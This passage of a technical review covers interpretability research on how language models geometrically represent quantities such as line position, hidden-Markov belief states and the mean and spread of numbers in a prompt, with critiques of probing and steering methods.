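| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

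The main finding also holds in other models. In those with good probes, the centroids follow a smooth curve in order of character count. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma-2 also contain features that peak at different points along the line, from beginning to end.

The open models' curves fit mostly within three dimensions, compared with six in Haiku. Their best layer was never among the first two, whereas Haiku has an accurate count after two layers. Size alone does not explain the open models' differences in performance, since the largest GPT-2 predicts far fewer line breaks than Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data matter more, but they did not test this.

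The probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. It is slightly higher in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicts nearly twice as many breaks. Gemma-3 predicts breaks well even though the probe's accuracy is low. Pythia-160m may represent the count without using it effectively, and Gemma-3 may represent it in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

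The largest weakness of this reproduction is its single line width. If every line is 150 characters wide, the character count and the remaining space always add up to about 150, so a curve that represents one also represents the other. Gurnee and colleagues could separate the two because they varied the width.

The single width also makes the curve's period harder to interpret. The T-Tech researchers fitted the angle of the centroids in the first two components and found that a full turn takes about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, which they note matches the line width. But the counts also range over about 150 values, and any smooth curve that goes around once will have a period close to the range of the data. Wrapping the same text at 80 characters would help to separate these explanations.

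Sinii and Balagansky provide evidence for an ordered curve in open models. They did not intervene on the models or look for boundary heads, so their work does not show whether these models use the mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues describe for Haiku.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides some causal evidence from a small transformer trained on synthetic text with one line width. During training, accurate line breaks appear at about the same time as a one-dimensional curve that represents the character count. Removing the count subspace has no effect early in training and a growing effect as the curve forms. This supports a link between the curve and the ability to break lines, though a network trained on one line width does not need to compare two curves.

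### Other ordered quantities

Gurnee and colleagues also found rippled curves for the row and column numbers of tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied table positions, the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, and the size of numbers.

For bracket depth and table columns, one component captures over 90% of the variance among the centroids. Indentation needs two or three components, and number size needs four or five, with no clear order. Bassi and Tomar present the bracket depth and table column results as replications of the curve for character counts. But one dominant component suggests a nearly straight line, and it can also result from a single outlier. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for bracket depth 0 is far from the others, while those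 for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, which is weak evidence for a curve.

To look for rotation, Bassi and Tomar compared the distances between centroids before and after applying each head's query matrix. They defined a twist score as one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels roughly in order. For number size, Qwen's heads scored almost as high but scrambled the order. The score does not involve the key matrix, so it cannot show that a head compares two quantities as a boundary head does.

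Bassi and Tomar also replaced the components of each token's representation along the three main directions with those from a token with a different label. This reduced the accuracy of linear probes at least 28 times as much as doing the same with random directions. The drop is unsurprising, since they chose the main directions to separate the labels. They acknowledge that the test does not show whether the models' output depends on these directions.

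### Describing the count by a curve or by features

Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of the same object. A position on the curve determines which features are active, and the active features determine the position, apart from small reconstruction errors. Which description is better depends on its intended use.

The features were better for finding the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and interventions but made little progress, because they did not know that Haiku represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the features, which did not require labels. Even so, dozens of the features seemed to respond to line breaks in some vague way until the researchers tested them on text with controlled widths. Sinii and Balagansky likewise found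 that automatic descriptions of such features often omit their connection with position.

The curve was better for explaining the mechanism. Describing a boundary head through features means listing how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature, which would take 100 numbers for ten of each. Describing it through the curve takes only a rotation and an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

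But a researcher must choose which quantity to average over before drawing the curve. This choice is easy for a character count and much harder for a concept without an obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues used only features to study the part of the computation that chooses the next word.

Averaging can also hide structure that is visible in the features. Three of Haiku's features respond to roughly the same range of counts, about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. Haiku therefore does not represent the count fully separately from the width, but the 150 centroids average over all line widths and form a single curve.

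## Belief states in transformers trained on a hidden Markov process

Researchers found the curve for character counts before they explained its shape. With some artificial data, they can instead calculate the expected shape before training the network. These data come from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between a few hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. The network is trained only on the tokens.

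### How an ideal observer updates beliefs

An observer who knows every probability in the process still has to infer the current hidden state from the tokens. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

Suppose a process has two states. State 1 emits token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, and state 2 reverses these probabilities. After each token, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees an A.

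The observer first multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that the state emits A, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both by their sum gives (0.8, 0.2). The process may then switch states, so the new probability of state 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the belief becomes (0.74, 0.26). The chance that the next token is another A is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

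One formula covers both steps:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, η′ is the new one, and x is the token. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. For token A, the rows are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the old belief (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26) again.

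The belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their number. It is (0.43, 0.57) after A then B, and (0.57, 0.43) after B then A.

### The fractal of Mess3

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that belongs to its current state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

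A belief about three states is a point in a triangle. Observing the token A moves a belief that gives all three states equal probability to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), near one corner. Each token maps the set of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy, and each copy contains three smaller copies. The result is a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale. It is not strictly a manifold, because it never looks flat up close.

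Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer only to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences, then looked for this fractal in its activations. The network had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. The researchers ran it on every possible input, calculated the ideal observer's belief for each, and used linear regression to predict this belief from the final layer's activation vector. The predicted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.02.

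Shai and colleagues tested whether the regression, which starts from 64 numbers, produced the right shape by overfitting. They fitted it on 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which preserves the target shape but removes its connection to the tokens, the regression placed every input at the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression error fell along with the network's prediction error, so the shape is not simply a product of the architecture.

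But these checks cannot separate beliefs from predictions. For Mess3, the update formula gives

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A's state)

and the other two tokens follow the same rule. The output distributions therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A network that represented only next-token probabilities would pass the test equally well.

### Different beliefs with the same prediction

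The Random–Random–XOR process, or RRXOR, can separate the two. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. It has five hidden states. The observer does not know at first where each group of three begins, and can pass through 36 different belief states while working this out.

In the sequences 100110 and 100111, only one grouping fits the rule. The first two bits end one group, 011 is a complete group, and the last bit starts a new one. The next bit is random, so the ideal output distribution is (0.5, 0.5) for both. The beliefs still differ, because the current group starts with 0 in the first sequence and 1 in the second. If the next bit is 0, the bit after it must be 0 in the first sequence and 1 in the second.

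Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained network keeps such distinctions by measuring the distances between its representations of the 36 belief states. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between the next-token distributions explained only 31%. In Mess3, both kinds of distance matched the distances between representations well, as the formula above implies.

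Activations can therefore separate inputs that have identical outputs. RRXOR has only two tokens, so the probability of a 1 determines the whole output distribution. Every output distribution is thus a point on a line segment, while the beliefs vary in four dimensions. Many points on an activation manifold can correspond to the same point on the output manifold.

The extra structure concerns later outputs. The distribution over the next *two* tokens would differ between the example sequences, because the first can continue only with 00 or 11 and the second only with 01 or 10.

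In the RRXOR network, no single layer represented the belief geometry well. The regression worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one vector. It makes sense that the final layer lacks some distinctions, because its output feeds only the unembedding, while attention at later positions draws on earlier layers.

The joined vector also gives the regression more weights to fit. It has at least 256 entries, and RRXOR can produce only about 1,050 different sequences of up to ten tokens, so the regression would explain about a quarter of the variation even in unrelated targets. The reported fit is much better than that, but Shai and colleagues describe the held-out and shuffling checks only for Mess3.

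Training on the next token can preserve information about later ones because a distinction that does not affect the current prediction may affect one a few tokens later, and training penalises errors there too. A recurrent network carries a single state from token to token, so that state must preserve every such distinction for prediction to be optimal. The requirement is less clear for a transformer, which can attend to earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear geometry they found is therefore a result of training that the task does not require of every network.

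### How attention builds an intermediate fractal

An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, but an attention head processes all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how one-layer transformers handle this mismatch, using versions of Mess3 with different probabilities.

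They began with the belief an observer would form if each token contributed its own correction, regardless of the others:

P(state) + Σ [P(state | one earlier token) − P(state)]

In Mess3, each step further back multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. This factor is 0.55 when x = 0.15. If each state emits its own token with probability 0.6, a single A raises the probability of its state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. After three As in a row, adding the corrections to 0.333 gives about 0.83, while the ideal belief is 0.79. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 and the ideal belief approaches 0.82.

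Plotting these sums for all inputs gives a second fractal, visibly different from the ideal one. Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal in the residual stream after the attention update. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The feed-forward update then stretched and compressed the shape into the fractal of ideal beliefs, though the researchers did not find a formula for this step.

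PCA revealed both shapes without using the correct beliefs as a target, although the result was sometimes rotated slightly to line it up with the theory. For the probabilities in the example, three components captured about 98% of the variance both before and after the feed-forward update.

The theory also predicts, from a property of the data, when a network needs more than one attention head. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the same token counts as evidence for a state at one step and against it at the next. One head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads can make contributions of opposite sign. At x = 0.5, networks with one head had an incomplete version of the fractal, while those with two heads closely matched the ideal one.

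The theory gives the wrong sign for the embeddings at the first two positions. Its predicted intermediate shape also becomes less accurate when the probability that a state emits its own token is below 0.2 or above 0.6.

### Separate beliefs for separate processes

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect belief states to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress them.

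One form of compression is to keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the process. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes with two others of similar size. Each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five processes' outputs, but the data did not show the network that tokens had parts.

A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need two dimensions each, or ten in total. After training, 11 principal components captured 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Results were similar in networks with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which is wide enough for the joint belief.

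Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes are independent of one another given the tokens. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later used more dimensions, which improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards representing the processes separately.

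The output may encourage this, at least when the processes are fully independent. The probability of a combined token is then the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, which the unembedding can compute directly from separate subspaces. The experiment also doesn't add to the RRXOR result, because each belief here corresponds to exactly one distribution over its process's next output.

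*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to processes that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence moved the output about 98% of the way to the new ideal prediction. When one process's tokens were hidden, the observer could no longer track the processes separately, so in one set of examples the ideal beliefs went from 8 dimensions to about 22.

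### Reading a belief and changing it

Like any linear probe, the regression can succeed even if the network doesn't use the directions it finds. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the original Mess3 network uses them by shifting its activation vectors along the directions from an ordinary regression. The output barely changed.

The problem comes from how regression assigns weights. On each principal component, the weight is

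covariance with the belief / variance of the component

so a component that barely varies can receive a large weight because of a tiny covariance. If the covariance is 0.001 and the variance is 0.0001, the weight is 10. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which adds a constant to the denominator. A constant of 0.1 would reduce this weight to about 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues compared ordinary regression with ridge regression at the penalty that gave the best steering, and with a search for directions that control the output.

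| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error in steering the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ridge regression was about 40 times worse than ordinary regression at reading beliefs but about 110 times better at steering. A held-out test does not reveal that ordinary regression steers worse, because ordinary regression also read beliefs more accurately on new inputs.

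The directions that did control the output gave a visibly distorted picture of the fractal. Emneby and colleagues intervened at the final normalisation, after which little remains except the unembedding. Logits follow the logarithms of the probabilities, which are curved functions of the beliefs, so we should expect a plane that controls the output there to look distorted. The distortion is therefore weaker evidence against the 2024 result than it may seem. However, the experiment shows that a clean fractal in a plane is not evidence that the network uses that plane. It does not show how the network uses beliefs in earlier layers, and it did not include RRXOR.

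### Beyond small networks and known processes

Every regression described here uses the correct beliefs as its target, which researchers can calculate only if they know the process. Part of the fit can also come from simpler information. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) planted a variable with eight hidden states and used ridge regression to recover the beliefs from a model trained on the text. The regression did nearly as well, with an R² about 0.08 lower, on a control model that had seen the eight states but could not learn how one leads to the next.

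Pretrained models are harder to study because nobody knows the process behind their training data. Researchers can instead prompt them with data from a source they control, such as a normal distribution or a hidden Markov process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models of up to 9 billion parameters with 20,000-token sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. For each sequence, they fitted a probe on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the rest. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes.

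For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms could. As with RRXOR, the models held information they did not need for the current output. The advantage was largest where the theory predicted, and it disappeared for Mess3, where beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent.

Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs at the last few positions. They used a regression from beliefs to activations, which avoids the inflated weights that Emneby and colleagues describe. In the last third of the layers, this moved the output close to the ideal prediction for the new belief. But changing a belief usually changes the next-token probabilities too, and that alone could explain the effect on the output. In a separate test, they changed beliefs in a direction that left the next-token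 probabilities the same, and probes could still detect the change in later layers. They could not establish whether this information beyond the next-token probabilities affects the model's later predictions.

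## How Llama represents the mean and spread of numbers in its prompt

Normal distributions are convenient for studying how a pretrained model represents what it has inferred from a prompt, because they have just two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and both can vary smoothly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with integers drawn from normal distributions. The prompts contained only the numbers and the commas between them.

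### A whole distribution at one comma

Llama-3.2 has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so Sarfati and colleagues rounded their numbers and kept them in that range. At each comma, the model assigns each of these integers a probability of coming next. The 1,000 probabilities form a histogram that researchers can compare with the true distribution.

In Llama-3.2, the final activation vector at the comma determines the whole distribution over the next number. No single vector does this in models that split numbers into digits, so the distribution takes more work to extract. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) studied such models, including Llama-2, in *Density estimation with LLMs*. To find the probability of 53, they multiplied the probability of a 5 by the probability of a 3 after that 5. A full distribution over two-digit numbers took eleven readings of the next-digit probabilities,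 and three digits would take 111.

Llama-3.2's output starts close to uniform and approaches the true distribution after about 100 numbers. It is also smoother than the histogram of those numbers, which is still ragged because most of the integers have not appeared. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is biased towards normal distributions.

The smoothness could also come from a method that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, such as kernel density estimation, which places a small bump around each observed number and averages the bumps. Liu and colleagues closely reproduced Llama-2's outputs this way, after adjusting the width and shape of the bumps at each point in the prompt. When the numbers came from a wide uniform distribution, the output first stayed near the most similar normal distribution, then moved towards the correct one. Llama-2 therefore seems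 biased towards normal distributions, but enough data can overcome the bias.

### A curve for the mean and a curve for the spread

Sarfati and colleagues recorded activation vectors at the commas for nine means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. They then kept the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. In a PCA plot of the second-to-last layer, each set of vectors follows a smooth, bent curve, and the two curves look roughly perpendicular.

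The corresponding output distributions also form two curves, which Sarfati and colleagues say mirror those in activation space. They judge this from the plots and do not compare distances along the curves. Some resemblance is unsurprising at this depth, because only one more layer, a normalisation and the unembedding come between the activations and the output.

### How intensive PCA draws probability distributions

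Sarfati and colleagues used ordinary PCA for the activations and intensive PCA for the outputs. Ordinary PCA is designed to preserve straight-line distances, which are a poor way to compare probability distributions and level off once two distributions stop overlapping.

The table shows this for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100. The last row gives the distance that Quinn, Clement and colleagues introduced along with intensive PCA in *Visualizing probabilistic models* (2018).

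| Difference between the means | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.343 | 0.627 | 0.930 |
| Intensive distance | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When the difference doubles from 200 to 400, the straight-line distance grows by only 25%. The Hellinger distance grows by 48%, but it also levels off because it cannot exceed 1. Quinn and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse in high dimensions, where most pairs of distributions hardly overlap and so appear almost equally far apart.

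Their solution starts with the sphere of radius 2, on which the squared chord between two distributions is 8(1 − overlap). If we draw N independent samples from each distribution instead of one, the overlap is raised to the power N. More samples therefore push every squared distance towards its maximum of 8. Quinn and colleagues go in the opposite direction. They divide the squared distance by N and let N shrink to zero:

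8(1 − overlapᴺ)/N → −8 ln(overlap)

For an overlap of 0.607, the expression (1 − overlapᴺ)/N is 0.393 at N = 1, 0.488 at N = 0.1 and 0.499 at N = 0.01, and it approaches 0.5 as N approaches 0. The squared intensive distance is therefore 8 × 0.5 = 4, so the distance is 2, as in the table. The squared distance is eight times the Bhattacharyya distance, so it has no upper limit.

To draw the picture, one makes a table of the squared distances between every pair of distributions. One then subtracts each row's and each column's average, adds back the overall average, and multiplies everything by −½. The eigenvectors of the resulting table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) describes the procedure as a generalisation of multidimensional scaling, the method that produced the horseshoe-shaped plots of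 politicians.

The intensive distance violates the triangle inequality, so some eigenvalues can be negative, and their square roots are imaginary. A gap along an imaginary axis reduces the total distance. Two points can therefore look far apart in a plot of the first two components even though the distributions they represent are similar. When Liu and colleagues used a symmetric version of KL divergence, Llama-2's final output appeared far from its target in the first two components, but a third, imaginary component nearly cancelled that gap.

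They avoided this problem in their main analysis by using the Hellinger distance, which makes intensive PCA equivalent to ordinary PCA on the square roots of the probabilities. In their comparison, this method gave orderly paths for Llama-2's outputs, while PCA on the raw probabilities gave erratic zigzags.

The choice of distance also affects how curved the output manifold looks. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the intensive distance is the difference between the means divided by that standard deviation. These distances add up exactly, so intensive PCA places the distributions on a straight line. With the Hellinger distance, the same distributions form an arch. Sarfati and colleagues do not state which distance they used for their plot, so the bend in the output curve for the mean is weak evidence of anything particular to Llama.

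### Paths through output space

A model produces a new output distribution after every number, so its outputs trace a path as it reads the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared these paths in Llama-2, Gemma and Mistral. When the numbers came from a normal distribution, the path ran from near the uniform distribution to near the true one. It stayed between the shortest route (the geodesic) and the curve formed by normal distributions of different widths. Two components captured about 90% of the variation in distances.

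How simple these paths are depends partly on the data. For a jagged, randomly generated distribution, two components captured only 55%. A short path also doesn't guarantee fast learning. A simple histogram estimator followed the geodesic exactly but was the slowest method to approach the true distribution.

Sarfati and colleagues then changed the distribution partway through a prompt. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300, and the numbers after that had a mean of 700. The standard deviation was 100 throughout.

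Before the switch, Llama's output has settled near the correct mean and standard deviation. Once the larger numbers begin, the output mean rises quickly to about 700. The standard deviation also rises, and takes about 300 tokens to return to 100. On a plot of standard deviation against mean, the path goes up and across, then comes back down at the new mean.

The activation vectors similarly move between two regions, one for each distribution. Their path has to pass through activations that produce wider distributions, so it can't follow the curve for the mean, where every point corresponds to a standard deviation of 100. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this departure from the curve as uncertainty about the source of the numbers.

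They compared Llama with a Bayesian observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. With little prior information, this observer's prediction after n₁ old numbers and n₂ new ones has approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

standard deviation = √(100² + 400²n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)²)

After 300 new numbers, the mean of all the numbers in the prompt is only 392 and their standard deviation is 196. After 1,000 new numbers, the mean is 500 and the standard deviation is 224. Llama adapts much faster than this, so it does not weight all the earlier numbers equally.

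However, this observer is ideal only if the distribution never changes. An observer who allowed for a switch would notice it almost at once, because each new number is on average about 3,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. After 100 new numbers, they could estimate the new standard deviation to within about 7%. Llama may therefore return to the correct spread more slowly than is possible, even though it does better than the observer in the paper.

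When a prompt contained ten blocks of 1,000 numbers with alternating means, Llama responded faster with each switch and its activations took a more direct route. Sarfati and colleagues call this early evidence that the model learns the pattern of switching as well as the current distribution.

### A probe for every value of the mean

The ordinary linear probes in earlier sections read a quantity along one direction. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced linear field probes, which assign a direction to each value of a quantity. These directions trace a curve as the value changes.

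Sarfati and colleagues trained nine probe vectors at each layer, one for each mean from 300 to 700. For an activation vector x, the score for a mean μ is the dot product of x with the probe vector for μ, and the highest score determines the prediction. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the activation vectors and tested them on the rest. They report four properties:

- Separability. Accuracy on the test vectors rises from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15, compared with 0.11 for guessing.
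- Continuity. Probes for similar means point in similar directions, and their similarity falls off smoothly as the means move apart.
- Interpolation. The probe for 350 resembles a combination of the probes for 300 and 400, with a cosine similarity well above the range of about ±0.02 typical of random directions in 2,048 dimensions.
- Local transfer. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 works on nearby pairs of means but gets worse on pairs farther away.

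High accuracy at layer 0 does not require much computation. If each number's embedding reflects the number's size, one attention head can roughly estimate the mean by averaging the embeddings.

The other three properties distinguish a field from a set of unrelated classifiers. Probes for cats, dogs and horses could also be accurate, but we would not expect a probe halfway between those for cats and horses to detect dogs. Interpolation is not fully independent evidence, though, because if the probe for 350 resembles both of its neighbours, it will also resemble their average.

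A probe can fail to transfer even along a straight line, so the local transfer that Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature could have another cause. A probe that separates 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325. Means of 600 and 650 are both above that threshold, so the probe puts them in the same class and scores 0.5. A test for curvature would have to reset the threshold for each pair and check whether the original direction still separates them, which Sarfati and colleagues do not mention doing.

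### How a value is encoded and how it is read out

The nine centroids show where the activation vectors for each mean lie, and the nine probe vectors show which directions distinguish one mean from another. The two sets can form different shapes because a probe, like the regressions on belief states, gives less weight to coordinates in which the activations vary more.

Suppose the centroids for two means differ by (1, 1), and activation vectors for the same mean vary independently in the two coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The best linear probe then has the direction (0.01, 1). Moving an activation vector along this direction changes the probe's output but does not take the vector from one centroid to the other.

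The curve of probe vectors can also be simpler than the curve of activations. At most layers, a few directions account for most of the similarity among the probes, although the number of these directions grows with depth before dropping at the last layer. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that deeper layers encode more features. But probes depend on their training as well as on the activations, so this trend is less direct evidence than the same trend in the activations would be.

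### Straight and curved paths to a mean of 500

Sarfati and colleagues used both curves to steer the output. Starting from last-layer activation vectors for a mean of 300, they tried to raise the mean to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The straight path adds half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300. The curved path follows a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the centroids for the means in between.

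By the time the output's mean reached 500 on the straight path, its standard deviation was much larger, whereas the output on the curved path stayed much closer to the intended distribution. The curved path's success is to be expected, because the spline passes through the average of vectors that already produce a mean of 500. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the intervention, so the test provides little evidence about how earlier layers use the curve.

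The failure of the straight path is more informative, because exact normal distributions would not fail in this way. The logit of a number x under a normal distribution is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant that the softmax ignores. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²]/(4σ²) = −(x − 500)²/(2σ²) + constant

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation. Since the unembedding is linear, a straight path would work if Llama's logits followed the formula exactly. The final normalisation should, if anything, make the distribution narrower, because the midpoint between two equally long vectors is shorter than either, and scaling it up increases the differences between the logits.

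One possible explanation is that Llama's logits depart from the formula for very unlikely numbers. If no number's probability fell below about 1/3,000 of the peak, the distributions at 300 and 700 would still have standard deviations of about 100, but averaging their logits would give a distribution with a standard deviation of about 150. Such a floor would also bend the curve of logit vectors, so it could explain both the widening and the curvature. Sarfati and colleagues did not test this explanation.

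Steering with the probes worked less well. Adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also pushed the output away from the intended distributions. Steering along a smooth curve through the probe vectors kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Sarfati and colleagues also found that displacements along the two activation curves do not simply add. When they predicted the centroid for each pair of mean and standard deviation by adding a displacement along each curve, the predictions did not match the real centroids, even though the curves look perpendicular.

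The formula for the logits suggests why. Raising the mean by 100 adds 100x/σ² to the logit of x, apart from a constant. This is 0.25x when the standard deviation σ is 20 but only 0.0025x when it is 200, so no single displacement near the output can raise the mean by 100 at every standard deviation.

### Agreement among models

Sarfati and colleagues found similar curves in other Llama, LFM and OLMo models that have a token for every integer from 0 to 999. The curves were clearer in deeper layers. They compared these models using only two-dimensional PCA plots, and ran the probes, switching experiments and steering on Llama-3.2-1B. Peronnet repeats the study with a Llama 3.2 model in a public notebook, *The Shape of Beliefs*, and extends the steering experiments to data on 90 cities and their monuments.

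Separately developed models also have similar paths through output space, and models in the same family are not necessarily the most similar. Liu and colleagues found that the path of the smaller Gemma model was closer to those of Mistral and the largest Llama-2 than to that of the larger Gemma. But all of this evidence comes from prompts made of numbers, where researchers know the correct distribution and can vary its parameters smoothly. Sarfati and colleagues note that continuous parameters are harder to find in ordinary language.

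## What output distributions reveal without access to activations

Sarfati and colleagues could record Llama's activations because its weights are public. With many commercial models, outside researchers can see only the outputs, sometimes including token log-probabilities. They can still learn a good deal about a model's geometry from these outputs, starting with a constraint imposed by the architecture.

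### The softmax bottleneck

Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the last activation vector, so the logits for any set of inputs span at most as many dimensions as the vector has entries. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that if a table has one row of logits per input, its rank, or number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the width of the residual stream.

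For example, suppose the final activation vector has two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The vector (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2. For any vector, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the negative of the first. Distributions over four tokens can vary in three dimensions, but this model's outputs stay on a two-dimensional surface. The surface is flat in the space of logits and curved in the probability simplex.

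If a model has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its output distributions lie on a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within a 99,999-dimensional simplex. This is a loose limit on the dimension of an output manifold, since the activations for ordinary text have an estimated dimension of around ten. But the limit holds exactly, and researchers have used it to find the size of commercial models' residual streams from the outputs of their public interfaces.

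It is less clear how much the bottleneck harms prediction. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* reports that the true next-token distributions in a sample of text have a good low-rank approximation, which the transformer does not fully use. Whether this holds for larger samples is unknown. The bottleneck may also slow training. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the change one training step makes to the table of logits has rank at most twice the width, while the ideal change can have a much higher rank.

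### Adding possible futures

The bottleneck concerns a single prediction, but sequences with the same prediction can differ in what follows later. For example, the RRXOR sequences 100110 and 100111 have the same ideal output distribution but allow different continuations. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) capture such differences by examining a model's predictions after many possible continuations.

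They define an extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a history *h*, which is the text so far. Each column stands for a pair (*f*, *z*), where the future *f* is a piece of text that might follow and *z* is a token that might come after it. The entry is

ln P(z | h, f) − the average of ln P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

Subtracting the average removes the constant that has no effect on the softmax output. The columns for an empty future contain the ordinary next-token logits. In the RRXOR example, the rows for the two sequences match in those columns but differ in the columns for the future "0".

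If the matrix has rank *d*, *d* numbers per history are enough to determine the model's predictions after every future. Golowich and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a much simpler model with the same outputs. That model keeps a state of *d* numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on each new token and its position, and computes the logits as weighted sums of the state. An ideal observer updates a belief state in nearly the same way, but its weighted sums give probabilities instead of logits. The theorem does not show that the original network stores such a state in any of its layers.

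### How quickly the singular values fall

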